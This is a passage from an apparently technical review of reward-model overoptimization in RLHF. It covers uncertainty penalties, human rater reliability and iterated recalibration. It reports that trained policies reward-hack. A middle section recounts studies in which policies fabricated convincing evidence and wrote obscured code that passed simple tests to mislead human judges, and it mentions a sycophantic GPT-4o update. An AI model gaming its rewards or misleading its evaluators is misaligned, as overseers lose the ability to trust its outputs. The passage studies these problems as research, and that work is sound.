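The matrix M is the sum of e eᵀ over all the answers in the reward model's training data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the level of caution. Suppose there are two features, and M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere because the training answers varied a lot in the first feature and little in the second. A new answer with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.10b, and one with (0, 1) has 0.71b.

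M does not depend on the human choices, so the uncertainty estimate measures how unfamiliar an answer's features are. It stays small for a common kind of answer that the reward model consistently overrates. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, however, the estimate rose as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score widened. An ensemble of three smaller reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries.

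Deducting this uncertainty from each answer separately can be too cautious. The researchers' training method, AdvPO, instead finds the worst last-layer weights for the policy's answers as a whole. If g is the average of e over the policy's answers minus its average over a set of reference answers, the total deduction is b × √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g). Suppose half of the policy's answers differ from the reference answers by +1 in the rare feature and half by −1. Separate deductions would take 0.71b from each difference, but AdvPO deducts nothing, because any error in that feature's weight that overrates one half underrates the other half equally. If the policy starts to produce more of one half than the other, AdvPO makes a deduction.

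Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on real human preferences and used GPT-4 together with human labelling to compare the resulting policies' answers. The table shows how often AdvPO's answers won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Assistant answers, won / lost | Reddit summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
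| Same uncertainty, deducted per answer | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Three-model ensemble, deducted per answer | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| LoRA ensemble, deducted per answer | 65.5% / 19% | 84% / 16% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

The reference answers explain much of AdvPO's gain on summaries, since its lead over PPO shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO could use them too. They also limit the loss of exploration by giving the policy a safe direction to move in. The version without them lost heavily, which suggests that excessive caution can do substantial harm. The researchers implemented the competing methods themselves, so the lopsided result against LoRA ensembles may partly reflect tuning.

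### Prediction intervals

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range of ratings, expressed as quantiles. The rating should fall below the 10% quantile, for instance, 10% of the time. Training the model this way requires numerical ratings, which comparisons don't contain.

A procedure called conformal prediction then corrects the width of the ranges. On held-out answers, the researchers count how many neighboring quantile steps the ranges must each span to contain 90% of the actual ratings, then use the same number of steps for new answers. If the new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the ranges will contain at least 90% of the ratings on average. Training a policy breaks that condition, and so does best-of-n, because the answers it selects are not a random sample.

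The method was designed for GRPO, and it shrinks an answer's influence instead of lowering its score:

adjusted advantage = S/(S + Nᵢ) × (scoreᵢ − group average)/√S.

Here Nᵢ is the error variance implied by the width of answer i's range, and S is the variance of the group's scores minus the average Nᵢ. The first fraction is the slope of the regression formula, with a separate error variance for each answer.

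In the researchers' example, a policy writes four answers to a request for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8 and a padded one full of buzzwords scores 20, while the group averages 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. If Nᵢ is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for the others, the padded answer's advantage falls to +0.40, but the useful answer's also falls, to −0.22. The unreliable 20 still counts fully in the group average, so the useful answer still scores below average. An average that gave uncertain scores less weight would avoid this.

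The reported tests cover only prediction. On the half of the test answers with the least uncertainty, the predictions explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variation in ratings on three datasets. The best competing methods reached 53%, 77% and 95.5%, and randomly chosen halves 36%, 56% and 85%. Pan and colleagues leave policy training largely to future work, although they claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking. The method's effect on a gold score and the amount of exploration it would prevent are therefore unknown.

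### Disagreement among annotators

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, also counts disagreement among the people who supply the ratings. The method divides instead of subtracting:

adjusted value = estimated value / (1 + λ × uncertainty),

where uncertainty is a weighted sum of two standard deviations, one across several value estimates and one across three annotators. The annotators were simulated, and the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots instead of language models.

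In the grid worlds, an agent should reach a goal worth 10 points but can collect points from trap squares on the way. On the largest grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, compared with 274 for the agent with discounted values. The standard agent's average reward was 166, and the other agent's was 1.2. Singha calls the low reward intentional because the lost points came from traps. But reaching the goal is worth 10 points, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent often missed the goal as well.

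Division also requires a meaningful zero, which reward models trained on comparisons lack. Suppose one answer scores 2 with no uncertainty, and another scores 3 with enough uncertainty to halve its value. The first wins, 2 to 1.5. If the reward model's arbitrary constant for that prompt were 10 points lower, the scores would be −8 and −7. Halving the second gives −3.5, so the uncertain answer would win. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the adjusted value assumes that values are positive.

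Annotator disagreement also differs from error in the score. People may split evenly over an answer to a contested question even if the reward model predicts that split exactly. A penalty on disagreement would steer the policy toward answers that nobody objects to, which developers may or may not want.

### Penalties on distance and missing data

A KL penalty does not depend on the reward model's error, so it heavily penalizes good answers that the reference policy rarely gives and lightly penalizes overrated answers that the reference policy often gives. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty did not raise the gold-score curve.

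In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalize answers that the reward model's training data do not support. Their reward model has a second output, which learns to predict the next token in the answers it was trained on. If a policy chooses a token to which this output assigns almost no probability, training gives that choice the lowest possible value. The researchers prove that, in theory, the policy converges to the one that the reward model scores highest among those that use only supported tokens.

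The reward model was more accurate on supported answers. When comparing answers from policy training with answers from the initial policy, it agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With their method, the gold score kept rising at all three sizes, while most alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models, eventually overoptimized. The method also let the policy reach larger KL distances than a KL penalty safely allowed, so it restricted exploration less.

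The reward model can still overrate supported answers, since it was wrong about roughly a quarter of those pairs. The preference data in *Helping or Herding?* included some lists, so this method would probably have counted a token that begins a list as supported and would not have stopped policies from overusing lists. The method also penalizes correct answers that need an unusual term. Dai and colleagues add that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answers.

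### Whether an update points the right way

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward model would have to change before GRPO pushed an answer's probability in the opposite direction. The direction depends on the sign of A, the answer's score minus its group's average. Let d be the distance between the answer's last-layer features and the group's average features. Changing the last-layer weights by a vector of length ε can change A by at most ε × d. The smallest change that reverses the sign of A is therefore

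|A| / d.

Answers with a small value have fragile signs. The SignCert-PO method replaces each A with its worst case, moving it toward zero by ε × d and past zero if the sign is fragile enough. With ε = 0.3, an answer with A = 1 and d = 2 keeps an advantage of 0.4. One with A = 2 and d = 10 ends up at −1, so training makes it less probable despite its high score. An unusual answer with A = −2 and d = 10 ends up at +1, so training makes it more probable. Unlike an ordinary penalty, the method discounts unusual low scores as much as unusual high ones. In each batch, it sets ε so that a chosen share of the answers, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, changes sign.

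The same gold-model experiments compared several methods. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the final policy's answers to reference answers. Ordinary training used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble with penalty | Behavior-supported | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
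| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

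The ensemble with an uncertainty penalty did worse than ordinary training on all four summary tests, and in one of them the policy ended up worse than it started. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, reported success. The ensemble had only three members, and a variance estimated from three scores has a relative error of about 100%. Larger members did not help. In the instruction tests, ordinary training made both policies worse, and most of the alternatives did little more than undo that damage.

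These comparisons favor SignCert-PO somewhat. Ono and colleagues had to write their own versions of AdvPO and the behavior-supported method, and several entries come from a single run. They also chose every method's settings using the gold model's results on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

Much of the largest gain also comes from protection against training for too long. With Pythia 1B, ordinary training peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. A developer who knew when to stop ordinary training would have closed most of the final gap. SignCert-PO also still needed the KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed under both methods when the KL weight was only 0.001.

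### Confident errors and good unfamiliar answers

Every uncertainty penalty relies on errors being larger where the estimated uncertainty is larger. The invented example below shows what happens when this is only partly true. In it, the penalty is one standard deviation of the ensemble's scores.

| Answer | True quality | Mean score | Standard deviation | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and scored correctly | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
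| Good but unfamiliar | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Overrated by some models | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Overrated by all models | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Without the last answer, the penalty helps. The two uncertain answers tie under the mean score, and picking one at random gives an average quality of 1.5. Picking by the penalized score gives the familiar answer, which has a quality of 2, but the best answer can no longer be picked.

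With the last answer included, the penalty leads to worse choices on average. Three answers now tie on the mean score, with an average quality of 1.33, while the penalized score always picks the one that every model overrates, which has a quality of 1. A larger penalty only widens that answer's lead over the uncertain ones. A penalty can therefore steer a policy toward errors the models agree on, because it lowers the scores of the uncertain answers that would otherwise compete with them.

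The other uncertainty estimates can also miss scoring errors. A last-layer estimate is low for any familiar kind of answer, and a behavior-supported penalty misses errors in answers that use only common tokens. A prediction interval can be narrow around a rating that the raters got wrong. Labeling only the most uncertain answers would miss these errors, so developers need human judgments of answers with high scores and low uncertainty.

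## Human judgment as the reference standard

Developers need human judgment to find a reward model's confident errors, so people serve as the reference standard. Metrologists expect a reference to be much more accurate than the instruments it checks, but human judgment of open-ended answers often isn't. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

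### How often people agree

In the classic preference datasets, two people who judge the same pair of answers make the same choice about 60–75% of the time, against 50% by chance. For Anthropic's 2022 data, researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) asked 50 people to judge pairs from the same data, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time.

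Newer figures depend heavily on the task. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of chatbot answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied physicians who checked medical answers against written criteria. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations. The raters in *MKA* (2026) checked professional work for specific facts, such as a computed value.

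| Task | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing chatbot answers (Jha) | Two experts | 49.9% |
| Comparing professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Experts in the occupation | 70.8% |
| Checking medical criteria (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Physicians, usually two | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |
| Checking specific facts (*MKA*) | Three people | 99.8% |

The rates are not directly comparable. MultiPref's raters could also choose a tie, which makes agreement less likely. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians who randomly guessed "met" 77% of the time would agree 65% of the time.

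Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two answers 80% of the time. Two raters then agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). Now suppose the worse answer contains an attractive mistake, so that each rater picks the better one only 20% of the time. They still agree 68% of the time. A majority vote of nine raters would be right 98% of the time in the first case and 2% of the time in the second. More labels reduce random error, but when raters share a bias, they only make the biased result look more certain.

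### Random disagreement and bias

On HealthBench, verdicts depended little on which physicians did the judging. Differences in physicians' general strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Clearer prompts would therefore help only a little, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation.

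No physician judged the same case twice, so these data don't show whether a disagreement reflects a lasting difference of opinion or a momentary lapse. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One person gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, 16.7% of ratings for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

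Such inconsistency does not seem purely random, so averaging may not remove it. The less consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings may be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent raters are not necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

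The choice of whom to hire can also introduce bias. Jha examined 2,885 comparisons in which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of them, and hiring more crowdworkers would not have changed that. Three language-model judges all matched the crowdworkers more often than the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The ranking of the six chatbots was the same under either group's labels, because most differences canceled out. A reward model learns from individual labels, so it may not benefit from this cancellation, though Jha did not train one.

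Random labeling mistakes do more limited damage. Suppose people prefer an answer 90% of the time and a fault reverses 20% of the labels at random. The recorded rate falls to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the fitted gap between the scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.05, but the better answer still scores higher. Wu found a similar pattern in real reward models. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap for a small model, and reversing 33% halved it for a larger one, while accuracy fell much less.

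Mistakes did far more damage when they were concentrated on close comparisons. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. People's preferences are probably least stable on close pairs. In another experiment, Wu asked participants to justify their choices but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. The swaps were harder to spot because the page did not show both answers again, and missing one does not mean that the original choice was wrong.

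### Policies that mislead their judges

A bias in human judgment becomes more serious when a policy learns to exploit it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with human judges. One policy answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Another policy wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. The researchers knew the right answers and compared the judges' verdicts before and after the policies were trained with PPO.

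They used two reward models for the stories, one trained on judgments of such arguments and one on general preferences about chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Reward | Increase in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
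| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' actual correctness barely improved. The trained story policy invented more convincing evidence, and the programs became harder to read while still passing the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

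In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's training setup. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model did not see the stories. A policy trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

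They repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both it and the policy the full stories. They also used a newer base model and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward model's score increased. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the policies for the other two rewards. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

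*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. They argue that many developers shorten inputs, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters without time to check a long source. Their experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than their paper's title does, namely that training can make wrong answers more convincing to hurried people when the reward model lacks the information to tell whether an answer is correct. It is weak evidence about training in which the reward model has that information.

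Other evidence suggests that optimization can exploit human approval. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which people tended to favor answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to optimizing for feedback from users rather than from hired annotators.

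Better tools can help human raters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which people caught more bugs in code when they could read criticisms written by a language model. But raters may have trouble judging whether such criticisms are correct.

### A calibration error that lasted 14 years

Physical standards can also be wrong for a long time. *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL* (Giblin, Fletcher and Porter, 2025) describes such a case at Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL). NPL traces its resistance measurements to the quantum Hall effect, which produces a resistance of about 12,900 ohms. Technicians work up from there in steps, comparing each resistor with one whose resistance is 10 or 100 times lower. At the end of the chain, they calibrate customers' resistors of 100 million and 1 billion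 ohms against a 10-million-ohm reference.

Wires and switch contacts added between 5 and 10 ohms to that reference. A voltmeter in the circuit provided the data to correct for this added resistance, but the analysis software used its readings incorrectly. Results from 2001 to 2015 were too low by about 0.7 parts per million, while the stated uncertainty for the smaller of the two resistors was only 0.4 parts per million.

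Routine checks missed the error. In 2006, NPL took part in an international comparison with a combined uncertainty of about 4 parts per million, too large to reveal the error. Technicians also saw occasional readings that were off by more than 10 parts per million, but they reset the equipment and tried again. Dirt on the same switch contacts caused these readings, so investigating them could have exposed the error years earlier.

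NPL discovered the fault in 2015 through research on whether a new current amplifier from PTB, Germany's metrology institute, stayed stable in transit. NPL's readings for both of the amplifier's channels were about 1.5 parts per million below PTB's readings from before and after the trip. It was implausible that both channels had shifted on the way to Britain and shifted back on the way home, so NPL examined its own equipment and found the fault within days. Because NPL had kept the raw data, it could recalculate all 93 affected calibrations.

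For reward models, asking the same kind of rater the same question again is like repeating a calibration on the same faulty equipment. The new raters may share the bias, or their labels may be too noisy to reveal it. A different kind of check, such as an answer key or an expert with the sources and no time limit, is more likely to reveal the bias because its errors are more likely to be independent of the raters' errors. The two-standard correction for ensembles needs standards with independent errors for the same reason. Developers should also keep every individual label. Jha could not use the HelpSteer2 dataset because it contains only combined ratings and does not identify the raters.

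Human preference has no reference standard comparable to the quantum Hall effect, which is used to calibrate electrical resistance. A reward model's chain of traceability ends with whichever raters someone hired. If two companies' raters disagree, no higher standard can settle which group is wrong. Documentation still lets others see where the chain ends. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks developers to report how many graders they used, how qualified they were and how well they agreed.

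### Whether there is one quality to measure

There are good reasons to think that people would often disagree even after enough thought, which makes the lack of a standard higher than human judgment matter more. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that treats disagreement among labelers as a sign of ambiguity or differing values. On this view, combining their labels is a moral choice about whose judgment counts, and a majority vote can leave some social groups underrepresented. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, also concludes that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal, even with careful instructions.

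Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish disagreements caused by different values from those caused by different interpretations of the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem. The remedy is to ask a clearer question, but that won't help if raters already understand the question in the same way and disagree because of their values.

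One reply is that specifying the population and the question can define the quantity being measured. "The share of adult users in Britain who prefer answer A to answer B after reading both with the sources at hand" is a definite number. If it is 60%, the other 40% are part of the result, not an error. Metrology accepts quantities defined by a procedure, such as a metal's Rockwell hardness. *Judging with Confidence* takes a similar approach by training automated raters to predict the full distribution of human judgments.

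Human preference rates can be measured, but they don't guarantee a single scale of quality. Suppose a third of the population ranks three answers A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, since each answer would have to score higher than itself. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% preference in every pair.

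Optimization can also produce a policy that rarely gives the answer a minority prefers, even when the scores are accurate. Suppose 60% of people prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. If the reference policy gives both equally often and τ is 0.1, the optimized policy gives the brief answer about 98% of the time. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires a judgment about what the policy should do, which better calibration can't provide.

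A declared question also works poorly where people have no settled view. The result then depends on small details of wording and may not carry over to a slightly different question. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend repeating some items and rewording others before combining the labels. They acknowledge that people are likely to have stable preferences in the many comparisons where quality clearly differs.

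### Experts and checkable answers

Experts notice errors that other people miss, but they are expensive and still disagree with each other. In GDPval, each comparison took more than an hour on average. An automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, only about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. A panel that works well at the start of training may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), when two graders scored the same answer, their scores were within 10 percentage points of each other less than half the time.

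Raters agree far more when they are asked only about facts they can check, as in *MKA*, where agreement was 99.8%. The raters there checked computed values, required fields and formatting rules, so their agreement is little evidence of whether a report is persuasive or well judged. A policy can also exploit incomplete checks. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the policy learned to pass simple tests without getting better at solving the problems.

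### Correcting many scores with few human labels

If human labels are too expensive to collect for every answer, developers can label a small sample and use it to correct a model's verdicts on the rest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two ways to do this when a language-model judge marks answers as correct or incorrect.

Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share

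p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

of all answers. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from disease screening:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If 60% of a policy's answers are correct, the judge accepts 66%, and the formula recovers (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 60%. The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones. When it is small, dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the estimates of p, q₀ and q₁.

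Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels instead. A refined version, PPI++, estimates

θ = human average on the labeled sample + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the labeled sample).

For example, suppose people accept 58% of 200 labeled answers, and the judge accepts 64% of those answers and 66% of 10,000 others. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 59%. PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

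The Rogan–Gladen correction can misrank policies when developers estimate q₀ and q₁ on one policy's answers and reuse them for another. Suppose a second policy is correct 55% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge rejects only 50% of them. The judge then accepts 72% of its answers. With q₀ and q₁ from the first policy, the formula gives (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 70%, so the worse policy appears to be 10 points better.

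Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction widened this false deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.4 to 49.3. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

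The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, a clear warning against applying the same correction to both models. On math questions, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, close enough that the difference could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, although the models were almost exactly equal. Similar values of J therefore do not prove that a shared correction is safe.

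Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so any bias shared by all the raters remains in the estimate. They correct a policy's average score, not the scores of individual answers, so they can show whether training helped but can't improve a best-of-n choice. A developer who calibrates a judge before training and reuses the correction afterwards assumes that the judge detects the trained policy's mistakes as well as it detected the original policy's, but training may have made those mistakes more convincing. Labeling answers from both policies avoids this assumption but doubles the labeling cost.

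## Repeated recalibration on new human judgments

People judge one set of answers, but further training soon leads the policy to produce different ones. Developers can repeatedly collect judgments of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again, which is called iterated or online RLHF. Bai and colleagues used it at Anthropic in 2022 to get more data on high-scoring answers, where their reward models were poorly calibrated. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations still collect comparisons only once, from policies that stay fixed.

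### One round of the loop

Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes at least two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers retrain the reward model on these choices, often together with older ones.
4. They optimize the policy against the new reward model, and its answers supply the next round.

Repeated recalibration can remove errors that disagreement within an ensemble does not reveal. Suppose five reward models all give lists one point too many, while people like lists and ordinary paragraphs equally. Optimization fills the policy's answers with lists, which then appear in the next batch of comparisons. The models predict that people will prefer the list 73% of the time, but people choose it 50% of the time. Retraining on their choices removes the extra point from all five models. Developers don't have to guess the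 error in advance, because the optimized policy produces the answers that the models overrate.

This works only if the pairs contrast answers that have a habit with answers that don't. If a share p of the policy's answers are lists, and the two answers in a pair are independent draws, 2p(1 − p) of the pairs compare a list with a paragraph. When p is 8%, about the share of lists in the preference data of *Helping or Herding?*, 15% of pairs make this comparison. The figure rises to 50% when p is 50%, but is only 4% when p is 98%. Once the policy has fully adopted a habit, comparing its answers with one another gives little information about that habit. Pairing new answers with answers from an earlier policy would restore the contrast.

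The loop is also better at correcting overrated answers than underrated ones. The policy learns to produce overrated kinds of answers, which people soon judge, and to avoid underrated kinds, which people therefore rarely see. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that ordinary sampling may never produce the best answer if the policy gives it a small enough probability. For example, if one answer in 10,000 is of the best kind, a round with 2,000 answers has only an 18% chance of including one.

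### What extra rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues used their fitted law for reinforcement learning to predict the effect of repetition. Suppose training covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL distance, in k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. One round gains (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)), so k rounds together give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds instead of one over the same distance therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. If βd is 1, the second round adds 0.69, the third 0.41, the fourth 0.29 and the tenth 0.11.

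The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It overstates the benefit of very short rounds, since it implies that gains grow without limit as rounds get shorter, and Gao and colleagues expect it to break down there. It may also overstate the loss from ordinary random error. Repetition doesn't change α in the formula, so the loss that the regression formula describes stays the same. But developers who keep all their labels have more data in each round, which should make the reward model less noisy.

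### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the loop over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to pick the better one. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model from the same pretrained starting point each time, then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty's weight was only 0.0001, which left plenty of room for overoptimization. They ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds and varied three choices.

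| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Newest comparisons only; a sample of the same size from all rounds; everything pooled | Pooling worked best, and the sample did slightly better than the newest data |
| Reward model | Newest only; mean score of all rounds' models; their minimum; their averaged weights | None clearly beat the newest model at 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | Original fine-tuned policy; last round's policy; a blend of weights | The original policy was the most reliable |

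After a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. After four rounds, with the policy restarted from the original each time, the score stayed positive at such distances, regardless of which data was used to train the reward model. The advantage of pooling was clearest at KL distances between 50 and 200.

The source of the labels evidently mattered as well as their number. A reward model trained on only the newest comparisons prevented the collapse, even though it had no more data than the first-round model. Pooling also increases the amount of data, to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so part of pooling's advantage may come from having enough data.

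For most setups, the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setup. The average scores understated this overoptimization, so the researchers also compared the full distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at large KL distances, most quickly in the first round.

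With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, how the models were combined mattered more. By the fourth round, taking the mean or the minimum of all rounds' models performed almost as well as pooling the data. Each member of these ensembles learned from a different policy's answers, unlike in the ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested.

Policies often failed to recover from early overoptimization. When each round continued from the last policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. With the same data sampling method, policies that restarted from the original policy improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to a loss of variety in the continued policy's answers, which leaves little for optimization to select from. Blending the policy's weights from the start and end of the previous round gave steady improvement on average,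 but the worst runs still did not recover. However, restarting discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds and limits how far optimization can go.

The loop is also not guaranteed to converge to a stable reward model, one that stays the same when developers optimize a policy against it and retrain it on the new answers. Earlier theory guarantees steady convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO generally violates this condition. With a weak KL penalty, a small change in score can make an answer many times as likely. A reward model trained only on the newest data might therefore lead the policy to return to an old exploit that no longer appears in that data, which could be another reason pooling helps.

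The most important limitation is that the judge was a gold model rather than a person. Its scores were consistent, and they could not be wrong because they defined true quality. People get tired, judge inconsistently and can be fooled, so repeated recalibration on their judgments can make the reward model worse. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, trained policies got hurried judges to accept more wrong answers, and repeated recalibration would use those approvals to train the next reward model.

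*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger in experiments with a weaker simulated judge. The policy was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses comparisons without a separate reward model, and new comparisons were collected from the current policy throughout training. When the judge was a small DeBERTa reward model, it often preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's more than 90% of the time, while accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 percentage points. The labels were always up to date but came from a poor judge, so collecting them more often would not have helped.

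### Reweighting old comparisons

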